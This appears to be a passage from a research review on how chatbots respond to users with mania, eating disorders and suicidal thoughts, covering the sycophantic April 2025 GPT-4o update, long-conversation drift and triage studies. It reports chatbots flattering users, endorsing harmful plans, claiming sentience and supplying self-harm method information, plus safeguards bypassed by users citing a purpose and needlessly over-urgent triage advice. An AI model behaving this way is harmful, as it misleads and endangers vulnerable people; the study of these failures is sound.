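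More recent work suggests that this bias varies by subject. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three preference datasets and reports that the replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. A model trained on such data might therefore be firm about arithmetic but too agreeable about a user's life plans.

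### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, reinforced negative emotions and urged impulsive actions. These responses are especially dangerous if the user is manic.

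The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including changes to memory and the use of more recent data. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

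OpenAI had run several kinds of checks before the release:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Safety tests covered some high-stakes subjects, including suicide, but concentrated on harm by malicious users. No test required for release measured sycophancy.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem.

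OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a particularly poor check for sycophancy, because people often like a sycophantic model.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed that something was wrong. That night it changed ChatGPT's system instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

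The company called its explanation an early assessment, and neither post measures how much each change contributed. GPT-4o also remained sycophantic after the company withdrew the update. In the October 2025 website audit by Kirgis and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o's sycophancy score was about twice that of ChatGPT-5. The April update seems to have worsened a tendency the model already had.

### What sycophantic replies do to users

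In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied whether chatbots approve of what users do, as well as whether they agree with what users say. A chatbot can validate a user while disagreeing with them, for example by reassuring someone who says they think they behaved badly.

The study, published in *Science* in March 2026, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 models. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. When users described harmful actions, including deception, irresponsibility and self-harm, the models endorsed 47% of them.

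Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own life in an eight-turn chat with a model that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Those whose behaviour was endorsed felt about 25% more strongly that they were in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those whose behaviour was criticised. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined a conflict and read a single reply.

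People preferred the sycophantic model, even though it gave them worse advice. Across the experiments, they rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. In the live chats, they also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more likely to say they would return to it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people enjoy believing they are good and fair, and that sycophantic replies support this belief without requiring them to change. Participants often described the sycophantic model as objective or honest, so many probably did not recognise the flattery.

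The participants were not patients, and their conflicts were ordinary. They reported their intentions soon after the chat, so the study does not show what they later did. Part of the difference could come from the effects of criticism, because the experiments had no neutral condition. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

The results still matter for mania and eating disorders because they show that approval can make even ordinary adults more confident in a doubtful position after one conversation. Whether people who are ill respond more strongly is unknown.

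### Whether agreement is always the fault

Agreement is often the right response. A chatbot should agree with a user who thinks they ought to call their doctor.

Sycophancy explains some of the harmful responses better than others. A chatbot that tells a manic user their plan can't fail is plainly being sycophantic. One that writes a restrictive meal plan or answers a question about suicide methods may be carrying out a request rather than agreeing with anything, and post-training rewards that too. Making a model more willing to disagree would not necessarily make it better at withholding dangerous information.

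Warmth is separate from sycophancy. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave some participants a warm, informal reply and others a neutral, machine-like one with the same verdict. The style did not significantly affect how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A chatbot can therefore be friendly while it disagrees, and a colder tone will not fix sycophancy.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found that training language models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, cite this work as consistent with their own findings. The result from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher is also compatible with that of Cheng and colleagues, who kept the verdict fixed and changed the wording, because training can change both.

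Warmth also keeps people talking, which may help or harm them. A chatbot that stays in the conversation has more chances to direct a suicidal person to help. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, note that callers to crisis lines often improve during supportive contact and that a sudden disconnection can interrupt this improvement. But a chatbot that is pleasant company at three in the morning may keep a manic person awake, even if it never praises their plans. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) argues that chatbots should aim to hand distressed teenagers over to human care quickly. It criticises chatbots for ending their replies with questions that invite further conversation.

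### How earlier messages shape later replies

An LLM writes each reply by continuing the text it has received, which normally includes the conversation so far. If the chatbot has already praised a plan ten times, more praise is a likely continuation. SIM-VAIL's results fit this account because concerning behaviour rose over conversations with manic users and fell a little when researchers rewrote one early reply.

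Models can also become less capable in general as a conversation gets longer, a decline Morrin and colleagues refer to as "context rot". The developer's safety instructions may also lose influence when they make up a tiny part of the conversation.

Researchers use the word drift for gradual change in a model's tone, apparent beliefs or character during a conversation. In a well-known early example from 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot crossed personal boundaries late in a long session with the journalist Kevin Roose. Microsoft acknowledged that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone and temporarily limited their length. Geng and colleagues (2025), cited by Moore and colleagues, studied drift more systematically and found that models' responses, including to a moral dilemma, changed substantially after ten rounds of discussion.

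Emotional conversations may lead chatbots to use increasingly personal language. Morrin and colleagues describe research in which chatbots' expressions of empathy, statements about themselves and talk of a relationship with the user usually began after the second turn and then increased rapidly. Testing one reply would miss this change, and testing five turns would catch only its beginning. The harmful conversations that worry clinicians can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

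Memory features can carry a theme into new conversations. A chatbot with memory may receive notes about the user or parts of earlier chats along with each new message. If the notes state as fact that the user has a special mission, starting a new chat does not give the user a fresh opinion. In its account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI reported that memory had sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. Common Sense Media says that memory can make a chatbot seem like a therapist who knows the user, which may discourage a teenager from looking for a real therapist.

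### Evidence that safeguards weaken

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its models' safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. Two months later, it published a test that used conversations of up to 40 turns about instructions for suicide and self-harm. Morrin and colleagues report that the August version of GPT-5 gave a smaller share of desirable replies as conversations got longer. The October version was more stable, which suggests that developers can reduce the decline. In December 2025, Anthropic published overall scores from multi-turn tests, but these did not show whether Claude's replies got worse as a conversation went on.

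Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested four chatbots with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab and published the results in November 2025. The chatbots were ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI running Llama 4. The testers played teenagers with 13 conditions, including mania, eating disorders and suicidal ideation, and used teen accounts where a company offered them. The chatbots often replied appropriately to single, explicit messages, but their "performance degraded dramatically" in longer conversations.

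Harrison Dupré, in *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*, describes one of the longer conversations. A simulated teenager with signs of a worsening psychotic disorder told Gemini that she had built a device for predicting the future and was special because only she received its messages. Gemini called this remarkable and said it sounded like "a unique and profound ability". Claude was relatively better at noticing such signs. Meta responded that the tests predated important safety updates, and Google pointed to its policies and safeguards for minors.

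Length may not account for all of the decline. The single messages stated a problem clearly, but the longer conversations revealed symptoms gradually and indirectly. A chatbot might have missed the same hints in a short conversation. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to put the same message at the start of one conversation and at the end of another.

### Chat logs from 19 users

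Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 users, or their families, who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some participants came through a support group, and journalists had already covered several of the cases. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats and GPT-5 for about 12%. One user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

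The researchers defined 28 behaviours, and Gemini 3 Flash checked every message for them. The table shows some of the results.

| Behaviour | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot summarises what the user said to show understanding | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
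| Chatbot claims that other people admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

The paper gives two overall figures for sycophancy, more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. Both are hard to interpret because the category includes summaries of what the user said, which good counsellors also use. The figure for grand significance is a better sign of a problem, because such messages could directly reinforce a grandiose belief in someone with mania.

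Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the researchers checked all of them by hand. The chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue for longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Affection may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply attached may both express more affection and talk for longer.

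The study included only people who came to harm and had no comparison group, so other ChatGPT users may have received just as much flattery without becoming deluded. The automated labels agreed with the researchers' majority view on only about 78% of a sample of messages. Still, the logs show that chatbots produced these replies for real people over long periods, which tests with simulated users cannot establish.

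### Companion characters and therapy bots

On a companion app, the chatbot's role as a friend, partner or therapist can conflict with safety. A chatbot instructed to play a devoted friend may not disagree with the user because disagreement would be out of character, and a user attached to that friend may object when its manner changes.

Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, tested ten chatbots by posing as three troubled teenagers. The chatbots were ChatGPT and Gemini with instructions to act as therapists, the companion apps Replika and Nomi, two therapist characters on Character.AI, and four therapy products. Clark does not give the model versions. Each teenager asked each chatbot to endorse two dangerous or unwise ideas, for 60 requests in all. Clark praised the chatbots for being supportive and pressed them to take a clear position.

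The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 ideas (32%), according to the paper, although its tables add up to 20. No chatbot opposed every idea. Nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month without speaking to another human, and some offered to write to her parents to support it. Three endorsed suicide when she used a euphemism for it, apparently without understanding what she meant.

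One of the teenagers was a 16-year-old boy with bipolar disorder who had stopped his medication, was hardly sleeping and believed God had given him a mission. Four of the ten chatbots supported his plan to leave school for the mission, but all ten opposed his idea of trying cocaine. Cocaine was an obvious danger, whereas leaving school was dangerous mainly because of his mania, and several chatbots failed to take his illness into account even though he had described it.

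Some chatbots objected at first and then gave way when Clark pressed them, as a sycophantic chatbot would in a short conversation. Nomi endorsed five of the six ideas, Replika endorsed three, and ChatGPT and Gemini endorsed one each. One of the Character.AI therapists also endorsed only one, so playing a role does not always make a chatbot agreeable. The test is too small to rank the products, since it had one researcher, six ideas and one conversation per scenario.

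Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (May 2026) reported on more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps and found that the apps were frequently no safer than general-purpose chatbots.

#### A larger comparison at two stages of crisis

Liao, Lim and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, in October 2026. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. They tested Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general-purpose chatbots through their public interfaces. A language model, Gemma 3 27B, played six suicidal people, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow. It played two versions of each person, one with suicidal ideation but no plan and one with an explicit plan.

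The researchers collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each between May and July 2026. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as glorifying suicide, validating harmful beliefs, replacing professional care and giving method information. One reply could receive several flags. The table shows the share of conversations with at least five flags.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
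|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general-purpose chatbots. Even Claude Sonnet 5, the safest, had at least one flag in 46.7% of its conversations.

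The most worrying results came from users who had a suicide plan. Replika averaged 6.0 harmful flags per conversation when users had suicidal ideation and 18.0 when they had a plan, and the Character.AI "Best Friend" went from 10.6 to 21.2. The companion apps glorified or normalised suicide, encouraged a step towards it or gave method information in 70.8% of their conversations with users who had a plan. Grok 4.3 also did worse with these users than with those who had ideation, whereas GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had fewer conversations with five or more flags. Explicit danger seems to have triggered the safeguards of some general-purpose chatbots but not those of the companion apps.

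A companion role doesn't fully explain the failures. The three Character.AI characters ran on the same model, and the "Best Friend" did about as badly as the "Bully Cheerleader". Grok 4.3 had no companion character in this test but received as many harmful flags on average as Replika. Liao and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the failures come from training, system instructions or product design.

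The scores depend heavily on one LLM judge, which comes from the same company as GPT-5.5. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but not the judge's ratings of the conversations. The judge may also have been more sensitive to harm when users spoke openly about a plan. Because every conversation had 20 turns, the comparison provides little evidence about a user who returns to the same character every night for months.

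## Why chatbots miss risk that users do not state

A chatbot can give a dangerous reply by treating a person at risk like any other user, even if it doesn't agree with anything the person says. This is most likely when the person has not mentioned the risk. Pucci and colleagues point out that people with eating disorders may hide the disorder or give misleading details to stay anonymous. The chatbot then has to infer the danger from cues such as several nights without sleep or guilt after a meal.

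It can fail in three ways:

- **Missed cue.** The model does not pick up the cue, or does not connect it with danger.
- **Literal answer.** The model picks up the cue, and may even express concern, but still supplies what the user asked for.
- **Missing rule.** The developer has not trained or instructed the model to handle the condition differently, so picking up the cue changes nothing.

It is rarely possible to tell from a single reply which of the three failures produced it. If a user mentions being afraid to eat in front of others and the chatbot writes a strict meal plan, any of them could be responsible. But the distinction matters, because better detection will not help a model that already detects the problem and answers anyway.

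Common Sense Media calls missed cues "missed breadcrumbs". In its November 2025 test, the chatbots often suggested a physical or lifestyle explanation for a symptom, or focused on an unimportant detail and lost track of the main problem.

A chatbot can also notice a sign of risk but stop pursuing it when the user plays it down. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) describes conversations in which a child hints that someone who had been drinking hit them, then plays it down. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed to drop the subject and offered general support without returning to the violence. Grok also agreed to drop it, but first told the child that being hit counts even if the other person was drunk. Playing down a problem is weak evidence that it is minor, particularly in mania and anorexia, because people with these conditions often do not see themselves as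 ill.

### What a cue is worth

Even a good cue leaves a lot of doubt about whether a user has an eating disorder. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people ask a chatbot for a strict diet and 200 of them (2%) have an eating disorder. Suppose also that a cue such as guilt after eating appears in the messages of 40% of the people with a disorder and 4% of the others.

The cue will appear in messages from 80 people with an eating disorder and 392 people without one. The probability that a person who shows the cue has a disorder is therefore 80 out of 472, or about 17%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

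P(disorder given cue) = (0.02 × 0.40) / (0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.04) ≈ 0.17

The cue raises the probability of a disorder from 2% to 17%, but about five in six people who show it do not have one. Its absence is not very reassuring either, because 120 of the 200 people with a disorder never show it.

More cues help but do not remove the problem. If a second cue were as common as the first in each group and appeared independently of it, a developer could choose between several rules for when the chatbot should become more cautious.

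| The chatbot is cautious with | People with a disorder it protects | People with a disorder it misses | Healthy people it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 0 | 9,800 |
| Anyone who shows either cue | 128 | 72 | 768 |
| Anyone who shows the first cue | 80 | 120 | 392 |
| Only people who show both cues | 32 | 168 | 16 |

Every rule that protects more people also flags more healthy people. Real cues would probably perform worse than independent ones, because someone who mentions one cue is more likely to mention the other, so the second adds less information.

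The best threshold for caution depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If there is a 17% chance that a user has an eating disorder, caution is worthwhile when missing the disorder would be at least five times as harmful as being cautious with a healthy dieter. A balanced meal plan without numerical targets serves a healthy dieter much better than a flat refusal, so a chatbot that gives safe completions can act on weaker evidence. It can also ask a question, and the answer may provide another cue.

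An LLM does not normally do this calculation when it replies, but training makes it more or less cautious, which in effect sets a threshold, whether or not the developer meant to set one.

### The Stanford-led test

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) wrote ten messages of the kind a therapy client might send. Two messages indicated each of five symptoms: suicidal ideation, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessions or compulsions. A psychiatrist on the team based them on common clinical patterns.

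In one of the messages about suicidal ideation, the user says they have just lost their job, then asks an ordinary-sounding factual question whose answer could help somebody plan a suicide. GPT-4o said it was sorry, suggested contacting a mental health professional and then gave the information. The largest Llama 3.1 model also gave it, but the two smaller versions did not.

GPT-4o responded to the user's distress, so its reply looks like a literal answer rather than a missed cue, but the model may not have connected the distress with the question. Sympathy and a referral are standard responses to bad news, and a model can produce them without inferring why the user is asking.

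The test also included Llama 2. The researchers gave every model instructions based on clinical guidelines, which greatly improved the replies. They sent the messages both alone and after parts of real therapy transcripts. GPT-4o checked each reply against a narrow question, such as whether it supplied the dangerous information. In the results published in April 2025, GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models responded appropriately to less than 80% of the messages overall, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. These models responded appropriately about 80% of the time to suicidal ideation and almost always to mania. GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model responded appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time.

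Chatbots did well with mania in the Stanford-led test, but GPT-4o and other chatbots did badly with manic users in SIM-VAIL. The tests' designs may explain the difference. The Stanford-led test had only two messages about mania, and the team designed all its messages so that the replies would be easy to judge. In SIM-VAIL, simulated users kept asking for approval over several exchanges.

Moore and colleagues also tested five chatbots that the public could use for therapy. The chatbots responded appropriately only about half the time, and two answered the factual question that followed the mention of a job loss. Each chatbot received ten messages, too few to compare the products reliably.

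Most people who lose a job and then ask a factual question are not suicidal, but that does not justify answering only the literal question. Asking people whether they are thinking of suicide does not put the idea in their heads, so a chatbot can ask this before it gives the information.

### A crisis that the model could label

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026, *JMIR Mental Health*) provides better evidence that a model can recognise a crisis and still answer literally. The study tested chatbots on 2,046 messages from 12 public collections of counselling transcripts, forum posts and simulated chats. An LLM checked the messages for six types of crisis: thoughts of suicide, self-harm, acute anxiety, thoughts of violence, drug or alcohol problems, and risk-taking. About 60% of the messages indicated no crisis. Neither mania nor eating disorders had a category, although risk-taking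 can be part of mania.

The researchers chose GPT-4o mini to do the sorting after comparing three models with four human experts on 206 other messages. GPT-4o mini agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with one another (0.65 against 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The experts sometimes disagreed about whether there was a crisis at all. When one labelled a message as risk-taking, another saw no crisis in it 36% of the time.

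Five models then answered each message three times, with no earlier conversation or special instructions. GPT-4o mini scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The table shows how often each model scored 1 in the results published in 2026.

| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | At most 1.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
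| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The overall percentages look reassuring partly because most of the messages involved no crisis. The models generally replied well when users stated their distress. When a user asked for information that would be dangerous in a crisis but gave no reason for wanting it, the models were more likely to reply with neutral facts or even instructions, without asking about the user's safety.

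A model may recognise a sign of risk when told to look for one and miss it otherwise. In one example, a user asked a factual question about injuring oneself. GPT-4o mini had labelled the message as self-harm when it sorted the collection, using instructions that told it to look for a crisis and supplied definitions. When it received the same message as a chatbot, without those instructions, it gave a matter-of-fact list of explanations and did not ask whether the user was safe.

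The study illustrates this problem with examples but does not give a separate failure rate for indirect messages. Its scores also depend on GPT-4o mini, one of the models tested. GPT-4o mini's scores were within one point of a human expert's for 84% of a sample of replies, while the two experts' scores were within one point of each other for 95%.

### When one message contains every fact

If chatbots failed because they did not understand psychiatric danger, they would also fail when the user describes everything. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care.

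The researchers used GPT-5.4 to write 112 fictional cases, which a psychiatrist reviewed. The cases covered suicidality, mania with psychosis, eating disorders and other conditions, each at four levels of urgency. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each case into a message from the patient or someone close to them. The messages were typically more than 500 words long and ended by asking whether the person needed medical help and how soon. They contained every fact needed to answer that question.

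The table shows the combined results for the 15 chatbots. The researchers ran nearly all the tests in March 2026 and repeated a few in August.

| Correct advice | Chatbot was right | Chatbot's advice was too urgent | Chatbot's advice was not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care or a routine appointment | 46.2% | 53.8% | Not possible |
| See a clinician within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
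| See a clinician within 24 to 48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| Get emergency help now | 94.4% | Not possible | 5.5% |

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, always by advising care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. Two models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick, made 14 of these errors, and seven models made none. Of all 786 wrong answers, 97% were too cautious. The chatbots had the most trouble with intermediate cases, as they did in the RAND-led test of 30 questions about suicide.

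These errors seem to come largely from badly placed thresholds. The chatbots were fairly good at ranking cases by urgency, but they differed in how serious a case had to be before they called it an emergency. Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to give excessive warnings more often, the same trade-off as in the invented diet example. When the researchers adjusted each model's categories and tested the adjustment on reworded versions of the same cases, average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%, and no model missed more emergencies.

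#### Where the fault seems to lie

The triage results suggest that leading chatbots have a good deal of information about psychiatric danger, and that their main difficulty is obtaining the relevant facts, identifying them unprompted and acting on them. Wang and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, because the models they tested gave safer answers to the same question when a profile disclosed an eating disorder. None of the emergencies missed in the triage results involved an eating disorder, although other tests have found chatbots weak on that subject.

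Grok 4 is an even clearer example. It could recognise mania in a full description, but in SIM-VAIL, where it had the worst average score, it encouraged manic users who asked for approval. In the triage study, it had the highest overall accuracy of the 15 chatbots, 71.8%, and missed one of 26 emergencies. It was among the 13 chatbots that correctly identified an emergency in the case of a manic architect who was selling his assets to fund a delusional venture.

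Another important difference is that every user in the triage study asked for medical advice. To check whether the chatbots depended on the study's triage instructions, the researchers removed the definitions and asked only for a sentence of advice. The chatbots still identified 96% of emergencies. However, the users' messages still ended by asking about medical help, unlike a manic person's request for a sales pitch for a new company.

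The study therefore cannot show what a chatbot would notice in a conversation about something else, or whether it would ask for missing facts. It also tested advice about urgency rather than the three harmful responses, so a model that called the architect's case an emergency might still help him sell his house. No study seems to have given the same models the same facts both in a request for medical advice and scattered through an ordinary task. That comparison would make it much easier to tell whether models miss risk because they lack the knowledge to recognize it or because they fail to notice the relevant facts.

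The 5.5% figure also calls for caution. The same few cases produced most of the errors, so the plausible range runs from 1.8% to 15.9%. The figure rose to 8.1% when the researchers used clinicians' ratings to decide which cases were emergencies. Results from one test also may not apply to another product. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, mostly in general medicine.

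### Protection for suicide but not for other conditions

In most of the emergencies that chatbots missed, the chatbot's explanation described a person who was deteriorating badly or could no longer keep themselves safe. The explanation then often justified less urgent care on the grounds that the person was not suicidal or violent. One of the two models that underrated the architect's case gave this reasoning. These models seem to have used suicide and violence as the main signs of an emergency and given less weight to other dangers.

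Two studies from Northeastern University suggest that developers' safeguards have a similar bias. Schoene and Canca (2025) found that users could get past some chatbots' refusals to discuss methods of suicide and self-harm by claiming a purpose for the request, even after saying they intended to harm themselves. They argued that once a user discloses such an intention, strong protections should stay in place as the conversation continues.

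Schoene, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *One Year Later...The Harms Persist, But So Do We!*, extended the research to 16 conditions from the DSM-5, the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. They tried four ways of getting round the safeguards. The safeguards held reliably only for suicide and self-harm. Failure rates were as high as 100% for other conditions, including eating disorders, substance use disorder and major depression.

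Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* reports that the chatbots gave advice on suppressing appetite and hiding symptoms from doctors, sometimes to a fictional user who was a minor. They were more likely to fail when the user's intent was hidden. Claude was the safest overall, although Grok did as well as Claude's Sonnet model. The latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each failed 81% of the time, but the article does not give their version numbers. It describes eight chatbots, while the paper's abstract counts six models, and neither explains the difference.

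These failure rates come from deliberate attacks on the safeguards, so they do not measure how often an ordinary user with bipolar disorder or anorexia would receive a harmful reply. They are more useful for comparing conditions, because the researchers attacked the safeguards for every condition.

In other tests, including the mpathic benchmarks that Axios covered, chatbots also handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious dangers. Common Sense Media found that replies about explicit suicidal thoughts had improved greatly by November 2025, but that chatbots still missed signs of mania and disordered eating. However, of the six types of crisis that Arnaiz-Rodriguez studied, self-harm drew the most harmful or inappropriate replies, followed by suicidal ideation.

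### Why protection did not spread

Developers do not publish enough about their training to establish why chatbots have better safeguards for some conditions than for others. Written policies, training data and public pressure probably all contribute.

#### Written policies

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have stated policies on how their chatbots should respond to suicide and self-harm. According to Northeastern University, these policies do not explicitly cover many of the other conditions in the 2026 study. Moore and colleagues noted in April 2025 that OpenAI's only content moderation tags related to mental health were suicide, self-harm and violence.

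Developers use their written policies to create training examples, label data for risk classifiers and decide which tests a model must pass. If no policy mentions restrictive diets, a model can pass every test before release and still write a restrictive diet for a user with anorexia. Similarly, OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o reached users because no required test measured sycophancy.

Models often do better when told what to consider. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots through APIs in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers. In the results published in November 2026, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety checks with no special instructions and 24.9% with instructions suited to teenage users. This suggests that missing instructions cause a substantial share of failures, though many remain when the instructions are present. Without those instructions,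 most of the chatbots also became less safe on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse when a teenager objected to an answer.

Policies have already widened somewhat: by October 2025 OpenAI was tracking possible psychosis and mania as well as suicide risk, though not eating disorders.

#### Training data

Good training examples are easier to write for suicide than for mania or calorie restriction. Suicidal users sometimes state their intention, clinicians broadly agree that a chatbot should not supply a method, and a helpline is nearly always relevant. When a user asks for help with a diet or a business plan, the right answer depends on who is asking, so a developer would need many realistic examples of ill users who do not mention their illness.

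Such examples are scarce in the public collections used in the *JMIR Mental Health* study. Its test messages included 380 about suicidal ideation but only 19 about risk-taking, the category closest to mania. Developers also have their own users' conversations, but someone still has to recognise and label the cases in which the user hid the risk.

Training on obvious examples may also teach a model to react to alarming words. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that safety training could explain why chatbots often exaggerated the urgency of milder cases. The same training could leave a model likely to miss the risk in a manic user's cheerful message, because nothing in it sounds dangerous.

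#### Public pressure

Suicide has also attracted more public attention. In August 2025 Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death, for which the company denies responsibility. Northeastern University's article reports that ChatGPT gained more safeguards for suicide and self-harm over the following year. The lawsuit may not have caused these changes, but a company has an obvious reason to start with a danger that has already led to lawsuits and news coverage. A restrictive diet or a manic spending spree causes harm more gradually, and outsiders may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

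Starting with suicide is reasonable because a death cannot be undone, but chatbots' current levels of caution do not closely match the danger of each condition. Canca said that some models were much more guarded about gambling or insomnia than about eating disorders or bipolar disorder, "which are obviously much more dangerous". Developers therefore probably did not set these levels by ranking conditions by severity.

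## Whether chatbot responses have caused harm

Tests and transcripts leave little doubt that chatbots have given all three kinds of response. Whether those responses have made anyone more ill or led to a death is a separate question, involving three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The chatbot gave a harmful reply | A complete transcript, including what the person had already disclosed |
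| The person acted on the reply | Actions that match the reply and soon follow it, or the person's own account |
| Without the reply, the outcome would have been different | A comparison with similar people who received no such reply |

A person can act on a chatbot's reply and come to harm without the reply having caused the harm. Suppose that a woman with anorexia follows a restrictive meal plan written by a chatbot. If she already had a similar plan from a forum and would have followed that instead, the chatbot made no difference to her weight. A reply can also cause harm by leading someone not to act, for example if a manic person reads it and decides not to call a doctor.

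The third claim is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the chatbot. The chatbot need not be the only cause for the claim to be true. If a crisis would not have happened without both a sleepless week and a chatbot's encouragement, both caused it. In the English case of manic psychosis, the transcript and the patient's refusal of medication support the first two claims, but Shah and Morrin describe ChatGPT as one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

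Sometimes no single reply is decisive. Morrin and colleagues argue that risk rarely appears at one tipping point, and that lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people may come first. Assessing harm may then require comparing months of conversation with no conversation, which is even harder than assessing the effect of one reply.

### Two searches of psychiatric records

Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues at Aarhus University looked for signs of harm in the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with one Danish region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched about 10.7 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten alternative spellings of each. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers assessed these notes independently and resolved disagreements by discussion.

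They judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use. The table shows the main problem in the categories most relevant here.

| Main problem | Patients |
|---|---|
| Delusions | 11 |
| Suicidality or self-harm | 6 |
| Eating disorder | 5 |
| Mania, hypomania or a mixed state | Fewer than 5 |

The remaining patients had other problems, such as compulsions or anxiety. The researchers withheld exact counts below five to protect patients' privacy. They also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as to learn about their condition or feel less lonely, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

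Even the first of the three claims is uncertain for some of the 38 patients. The researchers' criteria for potential harm included asking a chatbot about suicide methods and using one in a way that contributed to an excessive focus on calories. A patient could therefore count as a case even if the chatbot had refused to answer. The researchers worked from clinicians' notes rather than chat transcripts, and they state that the notes are not evidence of a causal effect.

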